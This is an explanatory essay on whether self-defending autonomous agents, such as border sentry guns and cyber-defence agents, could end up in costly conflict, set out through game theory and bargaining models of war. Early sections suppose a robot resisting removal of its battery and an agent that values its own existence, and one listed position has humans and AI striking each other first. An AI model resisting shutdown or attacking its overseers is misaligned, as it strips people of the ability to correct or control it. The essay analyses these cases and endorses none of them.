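# Whether machines that defend themselves could be drawn into armed conflict

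## What machine self-defence is, and why wars nobody wants are a puzzle

Machine self-defence is action an artificial agent takes to stop another party from damaging it, disabling it or blocking its task. An artificial agent is a software or robotic system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. Armies have built or planned such systems to protect ships, vehicles and computer networks. Political scientists have long asked how states that want only safety end up at war. The same question arises for artificial agents that only protect themselves, against people or each other. Could they still end up in fights that leave every side worse off than peace would have?

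In an imaginary case, two automated guards face each other across a border. Each has a gun, a camera and an instruction to protect itself and its post, but no instruction to take ground. One night the northern guard swings its barrel south to follow a deer. The southern guard's software detects a weapon turning towards it and has about a second to shoot or hold fire. Similar hardware exists. Human Rights Watch (2012) described a South Korean sentry robot, the SGR-1, that could detect people in the Demilitarized Zone and fire on them if a human gave the command. Two such robots facing each other, with no human in control, would be close to the imaginary case.

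### Why a machine would defend itself

The simplest reason a machine might defend itself is that its makers ordered it to. Warship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles work this way, as do the software agents that Kott (2018) proposed for army vehicles and munitions in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*. Such an agent would live on the vehicle's computers, watch its networks while staying hidden, and destroy or degrade any hostile software it found. Kott expected human control to be impossible much of the time, because soldiers lack the skill and time and the enemy may be jamming or watching the radio link, so the agent would usually work alone.

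A machine may also defend itself because it has to keep running to finish its task. A robot carrying medicine to a field hospital cannot deliver it if somebody removes the robot's battery. If its planning system works out that losing power would prevent the delivery, the robot could resist the removal, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

Or the machine may value its own continuation for its own sake, as people do. Whether any machine does, or could, is in dispute.

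These motives look alike from the outside but require different remedies. A machine ordered to defend itself stops when its makers withdraw the order. The medicine robot has no reason to resist once a second robot takes over the delivery. Neither remedy would work on an agent that valued its own existence, so anyone who wanted to switch it off would have to offer it something or overpower it.

Calling any of these machines an "agent" is contentious. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues against using the word to define an autonomous weapon, because it takes agency to be a thick concept bound up with ethical and legal responsibility, and says only science-fiction machines would have it. The objection has force against that concept, but not against the thin one used here, which requires only that a system pick its own actions towards a goal and leaves open who is responsible for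 them. Similarly, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, defines lethal autonomous weapons the same way.

### Who fights whom, and what counts as armed conflict

The two guards may be fighting each other, in which case the parties are machines. A guard may instead be resisting a person, such as a technician who has come to shut it down. Or the guards may be instruments of two rival governments, in which case the real parties are states.

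Better-behaved machines would help least with the rival governments. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI agents which faithfully serve different owners can still conflict if their owners' interests diverge. A machine border guard that obeyed its government perfectly, for example, would still attack if that government ordered it to.

The legal meaning of "armed conflict" determines when most rules of international humanitarian law apply. In *How Is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024), the International Committee of the Red Cross reads the term to include any resort to armed force between states. There is no minimum death toll or duration, nobody has to declare war, and an attack counts even if the victim never shoots back. But the act must be attributable to a state, and it must be hostile rather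 than a mistake, so accidentally firing on an ally does not start an armed conflict with that ally.

The southern guard's shot fits this scheme badly. It looks like the government's act, because a government chose to install a gun that fires by itself. But it also looks like a mistake, because no official decided to attack and the software misread a gun barrel that was following a deer. If the northern army answers with artillery, the classification no longer matters in practice, since that reply is plainly hostile.

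The test is stricter when at least one side is not a state. The non-state group must be organised, with some command structure and the capacity to sustain military operations, and the violence must be intense. The ICRC considers it extremely unlikely that a single use of force would meet this test. Two companies' robots ramming each other in a warehouse would fall far short of it. Attacks on computers are harder to classify. Most experts accept that a cyber operation with physical effects like those of conventional weapons would start an armed conflict between states, but the law is unsettled on operations that only disrupt or disable digital systems. Whether an armed conflict exists does not determine who was entitled to shoot, which depends on the separate legal tests of self-defence.

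AI researchers use "conflict" much more loosely than lawyers use "armed conflict". Hammond and colleagues apply it to any case where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. If the agents share a goal and still fail, they call it miscoordination. Under their definition, a ruinous bidding contest between two trading programs is a conflict, though it is not an armed conflict in law. The term "costly conflict" falls between the two in breadth. It means an outcome that every party likes less than some settlement they could have reached, whether or not weapons are involved. The puzzle is why parties end up with such an outcome.

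### The puzzle

If the two guards destroy each other and the border stays where it was, both governments have lost a guard and gained nothing. If the south wins and takes a strip of land, the north has lost a guard it could have kept by handing over the strip, and the south has a repair bill it could have avoided. Whatever the outcome, both governments would have been better off reaching it without fighting.

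Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this the central question about war between states. He argued that even a war a government expects to profit from needs explaining, because the government would still rather have the gains without the costs, unless it enjoys fighting for its own sake. Many historians had thought that only unwanted wars needed explaining, since the expected profit is an obvious reason to fight. Fearon asked what stops the parties from agreeing beforehand on terms that spare them costs they can both foresee. The bargaining model of war developed from that question.

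Fearon sorted the existing explanations for war into three groups. People may be irrational, and ignore the costs or misjudge what their actions will lead to. Leaders may gain the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or rational leaders who do weigh the costs may still fight, which is the case his article is about. Each has a counterpart among machines. Faulty software can make similar errors. No soldier dies when a government loses a robot, so the people who give the orders may feel the costs even less. But Fearon's argument assumes only that fighting costs each side something, which is still true when machines fight.

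### Three small games

Game theorists write situations like the border case as tables. In the tables below, each guard either holds fire or attacks, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is the northern guard's payoff and the second is the southern guard's. A payoff measures how well an outcome serves the guard's goal, and higher is better. The numbers are made up for illustration.

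A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Behaviour can settle there even if no party likes the result, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | South holds fire | South attacks |
|---|---|---|
| North holds fire | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| North attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the south holds fire, the north gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding fire. If the south attacks, the north gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding fire. The north therefore does better by attacking whatever the south does, and the same is true for the south. The only equilibrium is for both guards to attack and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held fire. Jervis (1978) notes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that this result depends on playing only once; if the same parties meet repeatedly without a known end, attacking is no longer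 the only rational choice.

The northern guard's behaviour in this table hardly counts as self-defence. The guard attacks even when it is certain that its neighbour is harmless, because it gains 5 by doing so. A machine built purely for protection should not have payoffs like these, but it might if its designers scored it on the chance of surviving the year and a destroyed neighbour improved that score more than a peaceful one.

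**Assurance game**

| | South holds fire | South attacks |
|---|---|---|
| North holds fire | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| North attacks | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game is also known as the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Here each guard's best outcome is peace. The game has two equilibria, mutual peace and mutual attack, and which one the guards reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

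Let *p* be the probability that the south holds fire. For the north, holding fire is worth 4*p* on average, and attacking is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding fire is therefore better only if *p* is greater than 2/3. A northern guard that estimates a 60 per cent chance that the south will hold fire will attack, even though peace would serve it best. This is self-defence in the ordinary sense, since the guard shoots only because it might otherwise be shot.

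If both guards have armour, the one caught holding fire gets 1 instead of 0. Holding fire is now worth 1 + 3*p*, attacking is still worth 2 + *p*, and the threshold falls to 1/2, so the same 60 per cent is enough for peace. Jervis made this point about states. A country that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what an ambiguous move means, while a fragile one has reason to strike at the slightest provocation.

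**Chicken**

| | South holds fire | South attacks |
|---|---|---|
| North holds fire | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| North attacks | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken is named after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Mutual attack is now the worst outcome for both guards. If the south is certain to attack, the north does better to yield and get 1 than to attack and get 0. The game has two equilibria in which neither guard randomises, and in each of them one guard attacks and the other yields. In a third equilibrium, each guard attacks with probability 1/2, so they destroy each other one time in four.

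In the game of chicken, self-defence means refusing to back down. An engineer who builds a guard that never yields, and makes sure the other side knows it, can expect to get the payoff of 4. If engineers on both sides do this, both guards are lost.

Any of these tables can describe the same two guns. Which table applies depends on how the designers score the outcomes, how much damage a first shot does, and whether there is anything to gain by shooting a harmless neighbour.

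### The security dilemma, and two ways of striking first

In the assurance game, the outcome depends on the value of *p*, which parties can lower by trying to be safe. A security dilemma arises when the steps one party takes to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis contrasts this with life in a well-governed country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. States can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. British ministers saw that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to conquest, but they often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

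The guards have the same problem, because a faster trigger protects the southern guard but gives the northern guard less time to react. A weapon posted for defence can also be used to attack. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives the example of missile-armed drones on a reconnaissance mission, which their operators could switch to attack halfway through the flight. The neighbour therefore has to plan for what the machine can do, whatever its current orders.

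Scholars disagree about how much the security dilemma explains. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits Jervis with showing how states with compatible goals still end up in competition and at war. Fearon accepts that the dilemma may well produce arms races, but he thinks the step from arms races to war is left unexplained. The fact that my protection endangers you does not by itself explain why we could not negotiate an agreement, so something else must prevent one.

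Fear of the other side can lead to two kinds of first strike. In a pre-emptive attack, one side strikes because the other's attack seems imminent, as when the southern guard sees the barrel turn and fires. In a preventive attack, one side strikes now because the other, though not an immediate danger, looks likely to be stronger later. The southern government would be attacking preventively if it learned that the north would install a far superior guard next spring and bombed the factory this winter.

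States may one day have to decide whether to start a preventive war over AI itself. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what rivals might do if they expected the United States to be first to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. A rival that feared for its survival could be tempted to attack before the systems were ready, even at some risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest doubt that such systems would bring the overwhelming advantage some writers predict, but a rival's belief that they would could be enough to start a war. The writers they cite differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is.

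The two cases need different remedies. More time and better sensors might have prevented the guards' mistake about the deer. They wouldn't help with the factory, because the southern government has read the situation correctly but has no reason to believe any northern promise about how the new guard will behave once it is in place.

On whether machines that defend themselves would end up in costly conflict, there are five main positions:

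- Mutual fear turns defence into attack, because agents that would each prefer peace strike when they expect to be struck.
- Capable agents would reach a settlement, because fighting wastes something that they could divide between them.
- Humans and AI systems would attack each other first, because neither has good grounds to rely on the other's promises.
- Automatic responses escalate without anyone intending it, each reply more forceful or wider in scope than the one before.
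- Machines have nothing of their own to defend, so any war they fight belongs to the people who deploy them.

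## The view that mutual fear turns defence into attack

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that even people who want only safety will attack each other. He listed three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people invade for gain; diffidence, or distrust, which makes them invade for safety; and glory. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, identify the key step in his argument. Some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Their neighbours would be content with what they have, but they attack too because they cannot survive for long by only defending themselves. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, quote another passage, in which Hobbes says that although the wicked may be fewer than the righteous, honest people must still suspect everyone "because we cannot distinguish them".

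This view can apply to machines without emotions, because a machine's "fear" can be its estimate of the chance that the machine opposite is about to attack. If a few of the machines guarding a border have orders to attack, and all the machines look the same on camera, each one has to treat its neighbour as a possible attacker.

Thucydides explained the war between Athens and Sparta in a similar way. Envoys from Corcyra, who wanted Athenian help against Corinth, told the Athenians that war with Sparta was inevitable and that they should move first. Corinth's envoys scolded the Spartans for waiting while Athens grew stronger. Neither side wanted the war, but each became convinced that it was imminent. Baliga and Sjöström add the example of 1914. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. Russia's mobilisation therefore set off a German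 attack on France, even though Russia insisted that the mobilisation was not aimed at Germany. Historians dispute such readings. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted territory and commercial expansion in both world wars, which would make greed the cause. Case histories rarely separate fear from greed, so much of the argument now relies on models.

### How likely must an attack be before striking first pays?

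The two border guards face new payoffs, invented for illustration. Peace is still the best outcome for both, as in the earlier assurance game, but a guard that holds fire while the other strikes now loses heavily.

| | South holds fire | South strikes |
|---|---|---|
| North holds fire | 10, 10 | −20, 6 |
| North strikes | 6, −20 | −5, −5 |

Let *q* be the northern guard's estimate of the chance that the south will strike. Holding fire is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 10 − 30*q*. Striking is worth 6(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 6 − 11*q*. Striking is better once *q* passes 4/19, about 21 per cent. A guard that puts the chance of attack at 25 per cent will therefore strike, even though it thinks the south is three times as likely to hold fire as to attack and it would do best if both sides held fire.

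The threshold is low because wrongly holding fire loses much more than wrongly striking. A guard that strikes a harmless neighbour gets 6 instead of 10, a loss of 4, while a guard that holds fire against an attacker gets −20 instead of −5, a loss of 15. The threshold is therefore 4/(4 + 15).

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling examined whether a small initial chance of attack can grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears the other's fear. His example was an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other might, or because he thinks the other thinks he might.

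In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) mostly rejected the idea that mutual fear builds on itself until defenders attack. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking irrationally, for instance through madness or accident, and assumed that both sides knew both figures. With the payoffs he chose, a side would attack in self-protection only if the other's chance was above 50 per cent. If each side's chance was 20 per cent, both chose to hold fire and the risk stayed at 20 per cent. If one side's chance was 80 per cent, the other attacked to protect itself, and the first side, foreseeing this, attacked deliberately. In this model, fear either added nothing to the risk or made war certain. In Schelling's example of a householder facing a burglar, once both know that the basic risk is too small to justify shooting, further reasoning about what the other thinks changes nothing.

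Schelling did get a gradual spiral when he assumed that the players were nervous rather than calculating. Each man then becomes more likely to shoot as he grows more frightened, and he grows more frightened as the other man becomes more likely to shoot. A machine guard that always takes the action with the higher expected payoff behaves like the calculating player. One whose chance of firing rises with its threat estimate behaves like the nervous player, and two such guards facing each other could drive up the risk of firing without any change in their goals.

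### How fear spreads among agents that calculate

Schelling's calculating players know exactly how dangerous the other side is. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) dropped that assumption and found that each side's fear again multiplied the other's.

Another hypothetical example shows how. A large number of guards have the payoffs above, and each faces a stranger. Each guard also has a taste for striking, a number in its software that the stranger cannot read, which is added to its payoff from striking. The tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 4.1. A guard now strikes if its taste exceeds 4 − 19*q*. The rounds in the table are steps of reasoning that every guard can complete before any of them fires.

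| Round | Chance of attack each guard expects | Taste needed to strike | Share that strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4.00 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 3.54 | 14% |
| 3 | 14% | 1.39 | 66% |
| 4 | 66% | below 0 | 100% |

In the first round, only guards with a taste above 4 strike, and they would attack even a neighbour they knew to be harmless. Guards with a taste just below 4 prefer peace, but a 2.4 per cent chance of meeting a committed attacker is enough to make them strike. Their decision raises the risk for guards with slightly weaker tastes, and by the fourth round even a guard with no taste for striking does so. Every guard ends up with −5 plus its taste, when mutual peace would have given it 10. More thorough reasoning makes the outcome worse, since more than 97 per cent of guards would hold fire if they all stopped after one round.

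In the second population, tastes run evenly from −16 to 4.1, where a negative taste is a reluctance to strike, perhaps a penalty that the designers attached to shooting. The share that strikes starts at 0.5 per cent and settles near 9 per cent. Each extra percentage point of expected attack lowers the taste needed to strike by 0.19. In the first population, that change leads another 4.6 per cent of the guards to strike, so each round of fear is larger than the last. In the second, the guards' tastes are more widely spread, so the same change adds only about 0.95 per cent. Each round is then slightly smaller than the one before, and the fear stops spreading. But if the tastes ran from −15 instead of −16, every guard would strike.

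Baliga and Sjöström give the general rule for the share of players that attack. Their rule uses each player's cost of attacking, which for a guard in the illustration is 4.1 minus its taste for attacking. In the rule, µ is the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, *d* is the loss from holding back against an attacker, and *c̄* is the highest cost that any player has, with costs spread evenly from 0 to *c̄*. If *c̄* is below *d*, everyone attacks. If *c̄* is above *d*, the share that attacks is µ/(*c̄* − (*d* − µ)). The illustration has µ = 0.1 and *d* = 19.1, so everyone attacks when *c̄* is 4.1, and 0.1/1.1, or 9 per cent, attack when *c̄* is 20.1.

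Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 article covers costs that are not evenly spread. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of players whose cost is *c* or less. War is certain if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*, which they call the multiplier condition. Under this condition, every player would attack if it expected all the players with lower costs to attack. War is then certain however rare the committed attackers are, provided there are some. If low-cost players are too scarce for the condition to hold, and µ is small, there is an equilibrium in which some players do not attack.

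### When attack has the advantage and looks like defence

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when preparations for defence look like preparations for attack. The danger is greatest when both conditions hold, because a state that wants only safety must then arm in a way that alarms its neighbours, and has reason to use its weapons early.

In the illustration, the gap between −20 and −5 represents the first condition. Armour helps here as it did in the earlier assurance game. If a guard struck by surprise gets −8 instead of −20, it loses only 3 by waiting wrongly and still loses 4 by striking wrongly, so the threshold rises from 21 to 57 per cent. Jervis thought the harm from trusting wrongly was the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today will chase the rabbit even if he trusts his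 companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the Continent calmly from its island and act once an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait that long and claimed a right to intervene in its neighbours' affairs.

Machines can resemble either country. A lone post-mounted gun that one accurate shot would destroy is in Austria's position, as is a program that an intruder could erase before it could respond. A program that its owners can restore from a backup within minutes is closer to Britain's position. Jervis warned, however, that a state which becomes safe by being stronger than everyone else can exploit them from that safe position. Backups and armour plate avoid this problem better than a bigger gun does.

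The decision to attack depends on whether each side *believes* that attack has the advantage. Many strategists before 1914 believed it did, and trench warfare proved them wrong. A machine would act on the estimate its designers gave it or its training produced, so two governments with equally sturdy guard machines could still go to war if both had programmed them with a pessimistic estimate of how well defence works.

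The second condition is hard to avoid in software. The network defenders that Kott proposed would find and destroy hostile programs, and an attacker needs much the same ability. A government that discovers such an agent on a rival's network therefore learns little about its purpose. Purpose can be easier to judge from hardware. If a gun is bolted to its post and its shells cannot reach the other side's position, it is plainly there to stop people crossing. If a software setting limits the gun's range, the other side has much less reassurance, since an update could remove the limit overnight.

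### What messages and visible restraint can do

A guard's claim to be peaceful seems worthless, because every guard has a reason to make it. Even a guard that is about to attack wants its neighbour to hold fire. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and that the sender loses nothing by sending.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which cheap talk works. Each player says either "dove" or "hawk" before acting. The most peaceful types say "dove", and so do the toughest types, who are lying. Those in between, who are tough but still prefer peace, say "hawk". If both say "hawk", both hold back, because each knows the other is not a committed attacker. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both attack. If both say "dove", the peaceful types hold back and the liars attack.

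The types in between say "hawk", even though they want peace, because they care most about matching what the other side does, and after saying "hawk" they know exactly what will happen. If one of them said "dove", it might be facing either a peaceful type or a liar. Their choice to say "hawk" also stops fear from spreading. In the table above, fear spread from the committed attackers to the peaceful guards through guards with intermediate tastes. When those guards are not in the group that says "dove", the chance of meeting a liar is too small to make the peaceful types attack.

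In their model, the probability of peace approaches 1 as the gain µ shrinks and committed attackers become very rare. But this result depends on the payoffs. An attacking player in the model loses only µ if the other side also attacks, while a guard that strikes gets 11 less if its neighbour also strikes, so keeping the neighbour calm matters far more to the guard's choice of message. With tastes from 0 to 4.1, however the guards are divided into these three groups, some guard would do better by sending a different message, so the equilibrium does not exist for them. Even where it exists, the players may not use it, because there is always another equilibrium in which everybody ignores the messages.

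Visible restraint works much better. Baliga and Sjöström describe a version of the game, based on work by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which each side first decides whether to mobilise and only a side that has mobilised can attack. A side that stays unmobilised therefore proves its peaceful intent but leaves itself exposed. Suppose the guards with tastes from 0 to 4.1 must openly choose whether to load their guns. In equilibrium about 7 per cent load, and about 95 per cent of encounters end peacefully. Nearly all the remaining violence comes from committed attackers, who would have attacked anyway.

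Neither remedy deals with faulty sensors. Baliga and Sjöström point out that cheap talk can settle doubts about what the other side wants, but cannot fix a warning system that raises false alarms. If a guard's sensors wrongly report an incoming shell, a friendly message received a minute earlier will not correct the error. Baliga and Sjöström also show that a third party who wants a war can use cheap talk to worsen the spiral. On a border run by machines, a hacker with a forged radio signal might play that part.

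### What the argument needs

The spread of fear depends first on each side being uncertain about the other's preferences. Baliga and Sjöström note that the contagion cannot occur if one player's preferences are common knowledge. In the illustration, suppose the southern government publishes its guard's taste, and it is below 3.54, as it would be for 86 per cent of guards. A 2.4 per cent risk is not enough to make that guard strike. The northern guard can work this out, so it has no reason to strike either unless it is a committed attacker. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one. One government could therefore make peace possible by opening its guard's settings to inspection, even if the other did not.

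The mix of types also matters. Suppose 2.4 per cent of guards are committed attackers and the rest have a taste of exactly 0. No guard is close to the margin, and 2.4 per cent is far below the 21 per cent threshold, so the reasoning can stop after the first round. Mass-produced guards with the same factory settings might be like this. Guards from many manufacturers, with different settings and customer adjustments, would look more like the population in the table.

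Without an advantage in striking first, no amount of fear justifies a strike. If a guard that waited could still fight back on equal terms and get −5, waiting would never be worse than striking. Schelling concluded that a government may therefore gain by improving its enemy's warning system, or by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack. The northern government might fit its gun with a slow motor, or give the south a live feed of where the barrel is pointing. Similarly, if two partners who distrust each other keep separate padlocks on a shared vault and one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005) presents such cooperation as part of a serious military policy, not a renunciation of one.

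Fear can also keep the peace if a mutual fight is bad enough. If the payoff for mutual attack falls from −5 to −25, a guard that expects an attack does better to absorb it and get −20. Guards with a taste below 4 then hold fire whatever they expect. The game becomes chicken only for the committed attackers, with tastes from 4 to 4.1. They would still strike a neighbour that was sure to hold fire, but not one that was sure to strike. Baliga and Sjöström say that uncertainty can promote peace in games like chicken because it restrains the greedy.

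The last requirement is that neither side can verify what the other intends. Machines might have an advantage over governments here, because their intentions are partly written in code that another party could in principle inspect. This possibility matters greatly to people who expect capable agents to bargain. But an inspection shows only what the code was at the time. Jervis observed that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors, or even their own future selves. A software update can change a machine's aims faster than an election changes a government's. The fear view is strongest on this point, since the neighbour must judge both the machine and everyone with permission to modify it.

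### Guards that run nearly the same software

Someone might reply that artificial agents will often be close copies of each other, and that copies can predict each other's restraint. If both guards run the same program on the same inputs, they will reach the same conclusion. The only possible outcomes are then that both hold fire, for 10 each, or both attack, for −5 each, so both should hold fire. Copies of one AI model tend to act alike in experiments. The reply seems right for exact copies that know they are exact copies in identical situations.

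Two guards on opposite sides of a border would seldom be in that position. They would have different owners, orders and camera feeds, and each would need a way to check that the other was a copy. The theory is less reassuring when agents are nearly but not exactly alike. Baliga and Sjöström discuss a model by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which each player sees the true payoffs with a small error, so the players have almost the same information. Under certain conditions, each player then takes the risk-dominant action. In a symmetric game like this one, that action has the higher expected payoff if the other side is equally likely to do either thing.

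The even odds come from the guard at the tipping point, whose reading of the payoffs leaves it indifferent between holding fire and striking. Its near-copy's reading is about as likely to be slightly higher as slightly lower, so the guard must put the chance that the near-copy strikes at about one half, well above the 21 per cent threshold. At even odds, holding fire is worth −5 and striking is worth 0.5, so the near-copies strike each other. With the armour that changed −20 to −8, holding fire would be worth 1 and striking would still be worth 0.5, so the same two guards would leave each other alone.

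## The view that capable agents would reach a settlement

In the example so far, the border guards could only fire or hold fire. If they, or the governments that own them, could also offer each other terms, they might not need to fight. People who expect capable agents to settle accept that frightened agents may shoot, but they see the shooting as a failure to reach a deal that better negotiators would have reached. They usually start from Fearon's bargaining model.

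### The deals that beat a war

Suppose two agents, A and B, both claim a strip of land. The whole strip is worth 1 to either of them, half of it is worth 0.5, and so on. If they fight, the winner takes the whole strip. A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, even if it wins. The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrative.

War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A therefore gains from any deal that gives it more than 0.5 of the strip, and B from any deal that gives it more than 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both.

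In the general case, let *p* be A's chance of winning, *a* and *b* the costs of war to A and B, and *x* the share A gets in a deal. A prefers the deal if *x* is greater than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *b*, that is, if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Fearon calls the interval from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b* the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever war has a cost for either side. A weaker party gets a worse deal, but there is still a deal that both sides prefer to war. If A were 95 per cent sure to win, B would rather hand over the whole strip than fight.

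Cheap robots would narrow the range of splits that both sides would accept. If each side loses 0.01 by fighting, rather than 0.1, A's share must fall between 0.59 and 0.61, and a small mistake about the odds is enough to miss that range.

The result assumes, among other things, that both sides know a true probability of victory exists, even if their estimates of it differ. It also assumes that neither side likes gambling, so each would take half the strip over an even chance of getting all or none of it. Fearon thinks few leaders have preferred such gambles, with Hitler as a possible exception. A machine's attitude to risk depends on how its designers scored it. An agent that got credit only for holding the entire strip would reject every split.

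Fearon also assumes that the parties can divide what they are fighting over. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and no one proposed alternating between the candidates. But Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because the parties can usually offer money or link the dispute to another issue. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible, so something other than indivisibility must prevent a settlement.

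That obstacle might be the lack of anything to bind the two sides to a settlement. Suppose A and B draw lots for the strip with odds of 0.6 to 0.4. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is more than either would get from a war. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing, while fighting is still worth 0.5 to it, so it will fight unless something binds it to the result.

### Secrets, and why asking does not help

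Now suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and neither will accept less. Together they demand 1.2 of a strip that is worth 1, so no split satisfies both. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates, here 0.4, is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 0.2.

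Fearon cites an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If A and B disagree, at least one of them must know something the other does not, such as the number of guns hidden behind a hill. Each should then doubt its own estimate. If they pooled what they knew and agreed on 0.6, the range of possible settlements would again run from 0.5 to 0.7. A lack of information therefore cannot fully explain war, and Fearon asks what stops the two sides from sharing what they know.

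He answers that each side also wants a good deal, which gives it reasons to bluff and hide things. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians made no real concessions because they thought Japan would not dare to fight. Japan could not correct them, because they had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

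War can also follow when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose both know that A has a 0.6 chance of winning and would suffer losses of 0.1 in a war, but A does not know what B's losses would be, and they are equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3. With losses of 0.05, B will fight if A demands more than 0.65. With losses of 0.3, B will accept any demand up to 0.9. If A demands 0.65, it gets 0.65 for certain. If it demands 0.9, it gets 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.5 the other half, an average of 0.7. A therefore makes the larger demand and accepts an even chance of war.

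A would learn nothing by asking B how much a war would hurt it. A soft B that passed for tough would keep 0.35 of the strip instead of 0.1, so both types would give the same answer. Fearon proves more generally that, as long as A does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Cheap talk did better in Baliga and Sjöström's model because many of their players wanted above all to match what the other side did, whereas here B wants A to believe it is tough whether or not it is.

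A party can make its message believable by doing something a bluffer would not dare to do, such as moving troops or staking its leaders' reputation. Actions that carry a real risk of war are the most convincing, so a rational government may run such a risk just to show that it means what it says. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg, and the warning changed little.

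If secrets about military strength often caused wars, leaders in a crisis should sometimes reason that an opponent who refuses to back down must be stronger than they thought. Fearon admits that he knew of no clear instance of this. He suggests that disagreements about strength may come more often from the difficulty of calculating it than from secrets. The same could be true of machines. Two agents with different software could look at identical data and estimate the chance of victory at 0.8 and 0.4, and sharing their data would not bring the estimates closer.

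### When one side is about to get stronger

Some wars can start even when neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B will bargain over the strip this year and next, and using it is worth 1 each year. A war this year would settle who holds it in both years and would cost each side 0.1. A's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be 0.8 next year, when its new guards arrive.

If B attacks now, it wins both years' use with probability 0.7, which is worth 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3. If B waits, a war next year will be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it, so A will be able to leave B with just 0.1 of the strip. Even if A hands over the entire strip this year, B ends up with only 1.1 over the two years, so it attacks now.

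Both sides would prefer a deal to war. War now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A. If A gave B 0.7 of the strip each year, B would get 1.4 in total and A would get 0.6. A would promise this today, but next year it would do better to demand 0.9, and B knows it. This is a commitment problem, meaning that one side cannot make a promise of future restraint that the other has reason to believe.

Fearon stresses that B fears the peace terms it would have to accept next year, rather than an attack. B also does not doubt A's motives, since any party in A's position would press its advantage. Publishing the guards' settings could stop fear from spreading among suspicious neighbours, but it would not ease B's fear.

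A might do better to stay weaker. If it limited its future chance of winning to just under 0.6, it could persuade B not to fight by giving up the strip this year, and would end up with about 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it gets from war. Similarly, European states that gained territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

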